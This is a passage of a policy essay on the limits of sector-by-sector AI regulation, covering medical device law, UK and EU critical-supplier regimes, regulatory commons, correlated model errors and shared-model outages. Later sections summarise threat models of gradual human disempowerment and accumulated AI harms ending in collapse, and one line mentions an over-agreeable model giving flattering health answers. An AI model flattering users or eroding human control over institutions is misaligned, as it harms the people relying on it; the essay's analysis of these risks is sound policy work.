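The FDA's August paper suggested letting developers file information about their models with the agency, so that device makers could refer to it in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that it would not amount to authorising the model. Groups representing hospitals and doctors asked the FDA to go further and hold technology companies responsible for the safety of these devices, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable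 for generative AI medical devices*).

Some financial regulators have long had powers over suppliers. A 1962 American law lets federal bank regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. The agency that supervises credit unions (small cooperative banks) had a similar power that expired at the end of 2001, and it has repeatedly asked Congress to restore it. Without that power, the agency cannot insist on inspecting a supplier, however many examiners it hires.

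### Britain and the EU reach further upstream

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then jointly oversee those services. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury designated no companies until July 2026, when it chose the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Part of the delay came from the designation process, as HM Treasury (2024) expected to spend about six months on each recommendation from the regulators.

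In November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as critical third parties, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is mainly an AI developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft do develop AI models, but the Treasury said that oversight covers only specific systemic services. Designating a company for its cloud business therefore does not automatically open its models to inspection.

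The law would allow the Treasury to go further. A parliamentary committee asked it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied in April that an AI provider would be eligible if a failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability (Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She said that financial firms were not yet using the more advanced forms of AI in ways that posed a systemic risk, but warned that this could change quickly.

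The EU has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its three financial supervisory authorities first collected financial firms' registers of technology contracts, as described in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They then assessed the suppliers on criteria including how hard each would be to replace, and designated 19 as critical in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them, along with telecommunications companies, data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms. No company on that first list was mainly a developer of AI models.

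### What a supervisor could demand

If the Treasury designated an AI developer, British regulators could demand information from it directly. The developer would have to follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'* compares to the principles for financial firms. They include managing risks effectively and dealing openly with regulators. More detailed rules would require it to map the people and technology behind its critical services, test how it would cope with a severe disruption, and report serious incidents. The regulators could commission an expert review or give the developer directions. In an extreme case, they could restrict it from providing services to financial firms.

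European overseers can require annual risk analyses and inspect critical suppliers on site, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third-party providers*. They give a supplier recommendations rather than orders, but they can penalize it for withholding information. As a last resort, national authorities can make banks suspend their use of the service. A critical supplier from outside the EU must also set up a subsidiary there, which makes it harder for a foreign developer to ignore the overseers. PayTechLaw put the initial staff at about 30 supervisors, fewer than two for each designated company, a shortage that more funding would help ease.

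These powers are designed for event risk. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, justified the British regime by saying that "a single failure can reverberate across the financial system". A supervisor could reasonably ask how a developer tests its updates, because a bad update might disrupt hundreds of banks. The supervisor would find it much harder to use the same powers to ask whether loan officers had become less careful after five years of using a model that never went offline.

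Financial regulators have other ways to look for slow changes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a mandate to watch the whole financial system, and it is monitoring the growing use of AI in lending and trading. Breeden describes work with foreign counterparts on whether AI agents trading in financial markets might behave alike and make a downturn worse. The Bank can look beyond individual firms in this way without any new power over developers, but only within finance.

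### What new laws would fix

A legislature could close much of the gap in European device law by changing the definition of a medical device, for instance to include uses that a maker knows to be common. In the United States, a decision by the FDA may be enough. Either way, the regulator could cover only a chatbot's answers about patients' own symptoms and treatment, much as the FDA approves a drug for one condition at a time. The developer could then test those answers or block them. If developers mostly chose to block them, people who cannot easily see a doctor would lose a source of help.

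Bringing chatbots into device law would also help with some gradual risks. A regulator could require the developer to study whether users put off seeing a doctor, and could compare users' health over several years with that of similar people who did not use the chatbot. Slow harm within medicine is therefore beyond a medical regulator's reach mainly when the product falls outside device law.

Closing the upstream gap in British finance requires even less, because the Treasury can designate an AI developer whenever it has the evidence. Other sectors would need legislation. A schools inspectorate cannot use a banking law to question the developer of a tutoring model. Under a similar law for schools, it would mostly learn whether the tutor was likely to go offline. To ask how the tutor affects children's learning, it would need a power that covers the service's effects as well as its resilience.

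Some uses would remain outside every sector. The FDA has noted rising demand for "AI therapists", and a chatbot sold to treat depression would be a medical device. A chatbot sold for companionship probably would not be, though people might have much the same conversations with it. Parliament could extend the definition of a medical device to cover emotional support, but it would struggle to justify including a companion chatbot and excluding a general one that someone talks to every evening. A medical regulator could demand corrections to an over-agreeable model's health answers, but much of the harm might come from ordinary conversation, which no sector regulator covers.

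## Why do problems shared by many regulators go unowned?

Some AI harms escape sector regulators because no regulator has power over them, and others because several do and each leaves the work to the rest. William Buzbee, a professor of environmental law, described the second situation in *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003). On a commons such as a shared pasture, each farmer grazes too many animals because the neighbours bear most of the damage. Similarly, regulators who share a problem tend to do too little about it because the others would get much of the credit for solving it.

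Urban sprawl is one of Buzbee's examples. Towns issue building permits, states plan roads, and federal agencies influence transport and air quality. Any of them could do something about sprawl, but it is nobody's job in particular, and the more bodies that could act, the less reason each has to do so. People who are angry about traffic don't know which office to complain to, so officials suffer little for ignoring them. An official who did act would use up a limited budget, annoy developers and perhaps offend another agency that saw the matter as its own.

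### Six agencies and one problem

Suppose any one of six agencies could solve a problem by using resources worth 4. Solving it would earn credit worth 12, but the public can't tell the agencies apart, so all six would share the credit equally. The agency that acts would use 4 and receive only 2. Each therefore waits, although the six together would gain 8 if one of them acted.

| Agencies able to act | Credit for each | Net result for the one that acts |
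|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +8 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 |

Even two agencies might delay, since the one that waits gets 6 for nothing and the one that acts keeps only 2.

A larger general budget would not change the agencies' choice, because each would still gain more by spending the extra money on problems for which it alone gets the credit. A grant reserved for the shared problem would change that choice if it covered more than half the cost. The six agencies could also split the cost, each paying about 0.67 for credit worth 2, but any one of them would gain even more by letting the other five pay. Or the legislature could make one agency responsible, so that it received all the credit for success and all the blame for failure. A regulatory commons is therefore a structural gap only where earmarked money and voluntary cooperation would both fail.

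Several agencies may try to claim a problem when it is in the news and the first to act will get the credit. Buzbee's theory of why agencies hold back fits best where success is hard to see. Gradual harms are usually like that, because nobody can point to the disaster that an agency prevented.

### Backup and vetoes

Shared powers can also be useful. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau argued that duplication makes government more reliable, just as it does an aircraft, because one agency may catch a harm that another overlooks.

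During the technology boom of the late 1990s, analysts at Wall Street investment banks publicly recommended shares that they privately thought were poor, which helped the banks win business from the companies that had issued them. The SEC could have stopped this, but New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, acted first, using a state law from 1921. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion. In this case the official who acted got the credit. Spitzer became famous and later won the governorship.

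Landau's argument has the same weakness as the official calculations for aircraft engines, because both depend on independence. Agencies in a regulatory commons each do less because they know the others are there, so they are not independent and can all miss the same harm for the same reason.

Overlap can also produce too much regulation when several bodies have to agree. Parisi, Schulz and Klick's *Two Dimensions of Regulatory Competition* distinguishes cases where one body's action is enough from cases where several must act. In its example, a barber deals with a Ministry of Beards and Mustaches and a Bureau of Mustaches and Beards. If the barber needs a licence from only one of them, a refusal from the other hardly matters, but if both licences are required, each body has a veto. The danger is a regulatory commons when any one of several bodies could act against a harm, and a veto when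 a useful project needs permission from all of them.

The LightSquared dispute in the United States is the usual cautionary example of a blocked project. LightSquared planned a national 4G mobile network on frequencies next to those used by GPS. GPS users complained that the network would interfere with their receivers, and regulators stopped it. Hazlett and Skorup (2014), in *Tragedy of the Regulatory Commons*, estimate that consumers would have gained at least ten times as much from the network as GPS users would have lost. In principle, LightSquared could have paid to fix the vulnerable receivers, and everyone would have been better off.

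Hazlett and Skorup blame the way the government had divided up rights to the GPS frequencies, which left LightSquared with nobody it could practically bargain with. Overlapping agencies are a minor part of their explanation, so despite their paper's title, they do not mean what Buzbee means by a regulatory commons.

LightSquared's later history is a better example of one agency getting in another's way. The company went bankrupt and returned under the name Ligado. In April 2020 the Federal Communications Commission authorised it to provide certain wireless services, according to Fed Circuit Blog. Ligado then sued the government, alleging that Defense Department operations prevented it from using its licence. In March 2026 a federal appeals court said it did not have enough information to decide whether such a licence is property, and sent the case back, according to Broadband Breakfast's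 *Federal Circuit Sends Spectrum Property Rights Case Back for More Briefing* (2026). If Ligado is right, the Commission's permission was of little use without the military's cooperation.

For AI, this is a reason to be careful about which powers a new body receives. Letting it act when the other regulators don't would provide backup, but requiring its approval for every product, on top of existing approvals, would add another veto.

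### Britain's trial since 2023

Many countries leave AI to existing regulators by default. The United Kingdom did so deliberately, with a central team to coordinate the regulators, and has kept to the policy for almost four years. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked regulators to apply five common principles within their own sectors, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest decisions. It proposed no AI regulator and at first gave existing regulators no new legal duties.

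Ministers expected some risks to fall between regulators' remits, so the government took on coordinating functions. Officials were to assess AI risks across the economy, look for new ones, monitor how well the framework worked and help regulators give consistent guidance. The regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance already belonged to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the first three had founded in 2020. In February 2024 the government added £10 million for regulators' AI skills and asked the main regulators to publish their plans by the end of April.

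All of this made it easier for regulators to act. A regulator that can use somebody else's research has less investigating to do itself. But neither the central team nor the forum could order a regulator to take a problem on.

In *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, examined the plan and found that large parts of the economy were unregulated or only partly regulated. These included recruitment and employment, much of the private sector outside regulated industries, and central government work such as administering benefits and detecting tax fraud. The Institute also found an uneven patchwork of regulators in education and policing.

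The problem differs between these areas. No sector regulator oversees a ministry that uses AI to look for fraud, so the difficulty there is a lack of regulatory power. Recruitment looks more like a regulatory commons. If software rejected job applicants unfairly, the equality commission could treat it as discrimination, the data protection authority could treat it as misuse of personal data, and the inspectorate for employment agencies could pursue any agency that used the software.

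One of them, the data protection authority (the Information Commissioner's Office), did act. In November 2024 it published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from their name. The office made almost 300 recommendations. This is good evidence that shared responsibility does not always lead to inaction, at least when one regulator's mandate crosses sectors. However, the audits were about compliance with data protection law and were not designed to find out whether automated screening was gradually narrowing the range of people who enter a profession.

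### What the government conceded about general-purpose models

In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government acknowledged that highly capable general-purpose models were a challenge for its context-based approach to regulation. Existing law mostly binds the organisations that use a model, and they may be badly placed to find or fix a fault that arose in training. The government expected that every country would eventually need legislation, once governments understood the risks better. In July, the new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws, that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models.

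No such law had followed by late 2026. In November 2025 a Conservative peer asked when the government would publish its consultation and introduce a bill, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records. Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, defended the existing approach that day, according to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*. The law firm also says that the 2023 white paper had expected regulators to use their enforcement powers on AI, while the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote innovation in their sectors. A regulator that ministers judge on growth has even less reason to volunteer for an unpopular problem that it shares with others.

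The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let departments revise or repeal rules they consider outdated (Bacudo, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*, 2026).

By the autumn, ministers were sending mixed signals. In September the government declined to support a private member's bill to ban superintelligent AI but said it was exploring narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Parliament's early child labour laws achieved little until 1833, when it created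 an inspectorate of four to enforce them. That month the government also proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues that the addition would give the government broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. It identified ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The committee praised the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, but pointed out that it "is not a regulator" and depends on companies' cooperation. Britain has therefore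 put much of its knowledge of AI models in a body with no power to give orders, and the regulators that have this power mostly deal with the models' users.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced an AI Cabinet Committee, which he will chair, and called for international agreement on human control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions another £500 million for testing frontier models, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The committee could decide which regulator should deal with a shared problem, if ministers chose to use it that way.

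A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), his reason was that Britain might lose access to technology developed abroad if it acted alone. This resembles a regulatory commons among countries. Many countries would benefit if somebody made developers prove that their models were safe, but the first country to do so risks having developers withhold their products.

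The British trial gives fairly strong evidence of a structural gap for frontier models. The government spent money on expertise and coordination, yet still concluded in its own response that rules for users might not reach faults in the models. The evidence is thinner for gradual risk, since almost all of the committee's ten gaps concern dangerous models and serious incidents. The central team was supposed to look for risks that cross sectors, but even if it found a slow harm, that would not make anyone responsible for reducing it.

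### Twenty jurisdictions compared

Most other countries, like Britain, have AI models built by foreign companies and regulators set up for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines nineteen such countries and the European Union. None is home to a developer of frontier models, so the United States and China are not included. Between June and July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for rules about general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning and detecting harmful uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a full search found no rules, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

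They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents imposed obligations without defining general-purpose AI or a similar term, whereas nearly half of the non-binding ones included a definition. Only two of the UK's sixteen documents had the force of law, and each applied to a single sector.

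The researchers also identified 144 bodies with some role in governing AI. About four in five (113) had mandates older than general-purpose AI. An old mandate can still be a good one, as European data protection law shows, and the older bodies hold nearly all the power to enforce rules. About 48 per cent of the 144 had that power, but only four of the 31 bodies created specifically for AI did, and one of those four existed only in a Kenyan bill. The British split between knowledge and power is therefore common.

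Older bodies can be effective within their own fields. None of the financial regulators' guidance on AI was formally binding, but Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of its 21 provisions as enforceable in practice, because a bank that ignores its supervisor's advice can expect the supervisor to raise it at their next meeting. The same relationship limits what a sector regulator can do. Only four of the 97 provisions in sector-specific documents called for evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four was enforceable.

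Bans followed the same pattern. The study counted 90 prohibitions on uses of AI, 24 on capabilities and 13 on harmful outcomes. Wang and colleagues might welcome that ratio, since they want regulators to concentrate on uses. About half of the bans on uses were legally binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. But a regulator can test for a capability before release, whereas it can usually enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. More than half of all the prohibitions did not specify how to detect a breach.

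These figures describe written rules, and Schwab and colleagues did not measure how well regulators enforce them. They also chose the jurisdictions for variety, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The study looked mainly for severe harm. It recorded no coverage in education because the classroom guidance the researchers found did not meet their threshold for a serious incident or systemic risk. A rule protecting pupils from gradually losing the ability to write might not have counted either.

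### Old reporting channels

The easiest way for a government to collect reports of AI failures is often to use an existing reporting system, because the firms know the procedure and the regulator already has authority over them. Banks already report suspicious transactions, for example, and companies report cyberattacks and leaks of personal data. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions that require or recommend reports of serious AI incidents, and eight of them use a reporting channel from another field.

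But a borrowed reporting channel usually still requires firms to report only the kinds of events it was designed for. Suppose a model used by an insurer begins to give customers bad advice about their cover. If no personal data leaks, the service stays online, and no payment looks suspicious, the insurer may have no duty to tell anyone, however many customers lose money, and regulators may not learn of the fault.

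Relying on one sector's existing system for reporting AI incidents can leave other sectors without a route, as in South Korea. Its 2025 AI Framework Act is one of the few laws outside the EU that bind developers of general-purpose AI, but neither the Act nor its implementing decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The only reporting provision identified was in the financial regulator's AI guidelines. These ask financial companies to report immediately, through the system already used for other financial incidents, if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has happened or may happen. The guidelines are voluntary, and there is no penalty for failing to report. If the same model failed in a Korean bank and a Korean hospital, only the bank would have a route for reporting it, and then only if the failure seemed to threaten the financial system. In July 2026 the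 government was consulting on a further rule for operators of high-performance AI, which might close part of the gap.

Governments can update what triggers a report without building a new reporting system. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake raises suspicion, and India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its cybersecurity agency within six hours. Both changes needed only new guidance from a body that already had the power to issue it, so gaps in reporting rules may be due more to a lack of attention than to a lack of jurisdiction.

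Gradual harm is harder to fit into a reporting system, old or new. Korea's guidelines are unusual in covering incidents that have not happened yet, but a firm must still recognise that an incident may be coming. If loan officers slowly become less careful, their bank has no incident to report. None of the reporting duties in the study requires anyone to add up the small failures of different firms.

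## Can harm build up when every sector's use of AI passes its own test?

Decisions that are each sensible can together produce a result that everyone involved would have rejected. The economist Alfred Kahn called this "the tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 paper. He taught in Ithaca, New York, which had lost its passenger trains. Travellers drove or flew in good weather and took the train mainly when snow closed the roads and the airport. Each choice made sense on the day, but together they left the railway with too little income to continue, and nobody ever asked the town whether it wanted to do without a train in winter.

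Kahn's general version of the argument, quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), is that if a hundred consumers each choose x and the market responds with a change a hundred times as large, those consumers might still have voted against the change. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which people choose. A sector regulator's approval is a small decision of this kind. A medical regulator judges whether a model is safe enough for hospitals and a bank supervisor judges whether it is safe enough for banks, but neither has to decide whether the country's hospitals and banks should all run on one model. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes this pattern in British finance, where each firm has good reasons to choose a popular supplier and the choices add up to "a collective vulnerability".

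### Five sectors and one model

Suppose health, banking, education, energy and public administration each depend on AI for an essential service, and each sector's regulator finds that its service has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five services fail in the same year is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion. If all five services use the same model and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 per cent.

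| | Five independent systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| A particular sector fails this year | 1% | 1% |
| At least one sector fails this year | 4.9% | 1% |
| All five fail this year | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |
| No sector fails in ten years | 60% | 90% |

Each regulator sees only the top row, which is the same in both cases. With a bigger budget, it could estimate the 1 per cent more precisely, but it would still learn nothing about the other sectors. Experience doesn't help either, because ten years without a failure are more likely with the shared model.

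Real systems share only some causes of failure, but even a small overlap can make joint failure much more likely. If each of the five sectors has a one in a hundred chance of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from a fault common to all of them, the chance that they fail together is about one in a thousand. That is ten million times higher than if their failures were independent. Engineers face the same problem with backup parts in aircraft, but there the FAA certifies the whole aircraft, while nobody certifies the five sectors together.

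Regulators could learn about the shared model by asking firms which one they use and comparing the answers, but acting on the answers would be harder. A bank supervisor who found that hospitals used the same model would have little legal reason to make banks switch, since the banks' own risk would still be 1 per cent. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* accepts that controls on individual firms help, but warns that even within finance, common weaknesses in widely used models could affect the whole system. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that no single institution can remove a risk that comes from a shared provider. It recommends supervising the provider directly and capping how far institutions rely on it.

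### How much the sectors share

A small number of models already support applications in health care, finance and education, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so one flaw could cause harm in several sectors at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent. But it adds that each company maintains several model families that fail in different ways, so a fault in one may not affect the others.

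Market share does not show how many essential services would stop if a model failed, because firms can depend on one supplier for work that they could do without for a day. In finance, three cloud companies supply 73 per cent of firms' AI infrastructure, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. Yet the Bank of England saw no systemic risk in firms' use of AI as of April 2026.

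Interruptions to AI services seem to be getting more common. Ookla, which collects users' reports of internet faults, counted the days on which ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot drew more than ten times its usual number of complaints. The total rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of those, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Part of the rise may reflect growth in users, because Ookla compared each day with the service's median for the whole period, so a fast-growing service would pass the threshold more easily towards the end.

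On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) notes was unusual. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, traced its trouble to a computing centre in Memphis and apologised to other companies that used it. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem. Nobody had confirmed a common cause by the next day. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* observes that simultaneous failures can affect a customer in much the same way whether or not they share a cause. A firm that kept Grok as its backup for Claude would have had trouble with both.

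A government can also cause a common-mode failure. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June, the company switched them off for every customer in every sector. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists regulatory action, security flaws and faulty updates among the events that could hit many insured firms at once. Insurers can cope with hurricanes because a hurricane starts outside the insured firms and has a measurable strength. They struggle to price a fault in a model because it has no such trigger or scale. Insurers wrote the first American wiring codes because they paid for the fires, but they will have less reason to demand similar safeguards for AI if their policies exclude shared AI failures.

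### Different models, similar mistakes

The obvious remedy is to use several suppliers, which should help with many outages but less with errors. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) points out that buying from two suppliers does not spread the risk of a flaw in the underlying model if both have built their products on it.

Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and about 14,000 questions and the other with 349 models and about 12,000 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, the figures were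 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models become more accurate, their mistakes may therefore become more alike.

Random choice is a weak baseline for independence, though, because some wrong answers are so tempting that two people who had never met would also agree on them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independent and on which models and questions the study includes. The 60 per cent figure is good evidence that models share errors, but it does not show how much of the sharing is peculiar to AI.

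Asking the same model several times is an even weaker check. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of any two copies had a correlation of about 0.68, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The ten copies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent opinions, according to the usual formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation. The group was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single copy 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

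Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market, and the result resembles a gradual harm more than an outage does. Up to twenty firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If twenty firms judged independently, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set, about 20 per cent got none. An official inspecting any one firm would find that it had interviewed a quarter of its applicants, as intended.

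Part of that exclusion may be justified. The firms all used the same job description, so an applicant poorly suited to one would be poorly suited to all, and human recruiters would also have agreed with one another to some extent. Theorists also disagree about the harm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring system can look best to each employer and still leave society worse off. Other researchers, whom Kim and colleagues cite, argue that applicants can gain on average, because those who receive several offers have more choice.

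### Ten plans for the same workers

Regulators often require firms to have a plan for when a system fails. Suppose ten sectors each plan to cover an AI outage by bringing in 5 per cent of the country's workforce, including retired staff, temporary workers and people from less urgent jobs. The country could spare 20 per cent. Each regulator can correctly conclude that its own sector's plan is feasible, but the ten plans together need 50 per cent.

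The plans would work if no more than four of the ten sectors needed them at once. If each sector has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year and failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about one in 40 million, which is too small to worry about. If all ten rely on one model and fail together, that chance is 1 per cent, and such a failure would leave at least six sectors without cover.

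Regulators could discover this problem by meeting to compare their plans, which would require no new law. Someone would still have to decide which sectors get the workers, but national governments often have emergency powers to do that. The gap may therefore be more organisational than structural, provided that someone checks before the outage how many workers the plans need in total.

The plans can also become less realistic without anyone changing them. When people expect AI to take over a task, firms stop training staff to do it and students stop learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". The 20 per cent might fall to 15 and then to 10, with each year's decline too small to alarm the regulators.

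### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence over society as a whole in a similar way. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on the influence people have because institutions need their work and spending. AI would reduce that need. Institutions would then drift away from what people want, and AI might act on the institutions' existing harmful incentives more effectively than people did. Drift in one institution would make the others harder to correct, until people could no longer influence what happened to them.

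Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and their spending largely decides what companies produce. If AI earned that money for its owners instead, companies would have less reason to produce what most people want. The spread of harmful ideas has been limited because movements that destroyed their followers died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without needing healthy followers. Governments need people to staff offices and armies, and those people can refuse an order that an automated police force would carry out.

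The links between institutions matter most for sector regulators. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, because of these links, a remedy in one area can weaken another. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would replace lost wages but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. It could restrict manipulative AI content, but that would give officials more control over what citizens hear. It could give voters more power over the government, but that would make policy more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion. A competent official responsible for only one of these problems might recommend the measure that addresses it.

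Harm can build up even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants and passes every test that sector regulators set.

### Accumulation and the final shock

Kasirzadeh expects a more violent ending. She imagines a world in 2040 in which AI has spread disinformation, weakened the security of household devices, extended surveillance and destroyed many jobs. None of these harms has brought society down. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, financial markets collapse, and people who no longer trust their governments or the news cannot agree on a response. A society without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

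Her account gives sector regulators more to do than Kulveit and colleagues' does. An electricity regulator can make the attack less likely with ordinary security rules. But if society is fragile enough, another shock could have the same effect, so preventing one trigger only delays the harm. Kasirzadeh wants monitors to look for signs that the accumulated damage is approaching a threshold. She acknowledges that researchers do not yet know what those signs are, so even a network of well-funded monitors might not know what to measure.

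Both accounts leave out most of the resistance that such changes would provoke. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sociological critique, argues that they include only feedback that makes the harm worse. People who lose their jobs or distrust AI can organise, strike and vote, and Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious conflict. But he also warns that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious conflict before anyone builds it, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.

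### Regulators at the points of entry

AI can replace people only by entering particular workplaces, and sector regulators control its entry into many of them. A medical regulator could require a doctor to review every scan, and an exam regulator could require a teacher to mark every essay. Such rules would also reduce the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They expect firms that keep close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, but a rule that binds every hospital removes that disadvantage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also places much of the work of managing these risks downstream of developers. Developers can hardly remove the general abilities that lead to gradual loss of control, because those abilities make AI useful.

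A regulator can restrict AI only for a reason that its statute recognises. A medical regulator can require a doctor's involvement in diagnosis as long as it makes diagnosis safer. If trials later show that the model does better alone, patient safety becomes a reason to remove the doctor. The effects on employment, tax revenue and the bargaining power of medical staff are outside the regulator's remit. A sector regulator that applies its own test honestly could therefore speed up the wider shift from human work to AI. Many of the businesses that adopt AI fastest, such as software and advertising firms, have no comparable regulator to slow them down.

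Sector regulators are better placed to reduce common-mode failure. A bank supervisor can require banks to keep a backup that uses a different model, which protects the banks whatever hospitals do. That protection is less certain if every sector chooses the same backup supplier.

### Laws that already cross sectors

Competition, labour, tax and election laws apply throughout the economy, so some of what these accounts describe is subject to law even though no sector regulator covers it.

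Competition law could stop two of the largest AI developers from merging, but in the United States and the EU it does not forbid a company from becoming dominant by offering a better product. If hospitals, banks and schools each chose the same developer on merit, a competition authority would have few grounds to object, even if their shared dependence were dangerous. Three developers can also compete fiercely on price while most of the economy relies on them.

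Labour law mostly deals with people who already have jobs. The American WARN Act, for example, requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. A firm that stops hiring and lets its workforce shrink as people retire doesn't have to give notice, and AI could easily replace workers gradually in this way.

Tax law can address the combined harm across sectors, because a government can tax AI profits in any of them. At present, though, it may encourage employers to replace workers with AI, since they pay social security contributions for a worker and few equivalent charges for an AI system. Kulveit and colleagues suggest progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human work, but they regard limits on AI's influence as stopgaps. Companies would have a strong incentive to avoid such limits, and countries that gave up some of AI's benefits might fall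 behind those that did not.

Election law can weaken the link between AI companies' profits and political power by limiting donations or making companies disclose them. Such law also protects people's votes, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that a government could count votes correctly and still not need its citizens for anything else.

These laws make the case against sector regulators less alarming, because a legislature could strengthen several of them without creating a new kind of regulator. But each law addresses only one step in the process that causes harm. A tax authority that made up for lost wages would have no duty to consider whether citizens were becoming too dependent on the state, the kind of side effect that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

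### Time to correct

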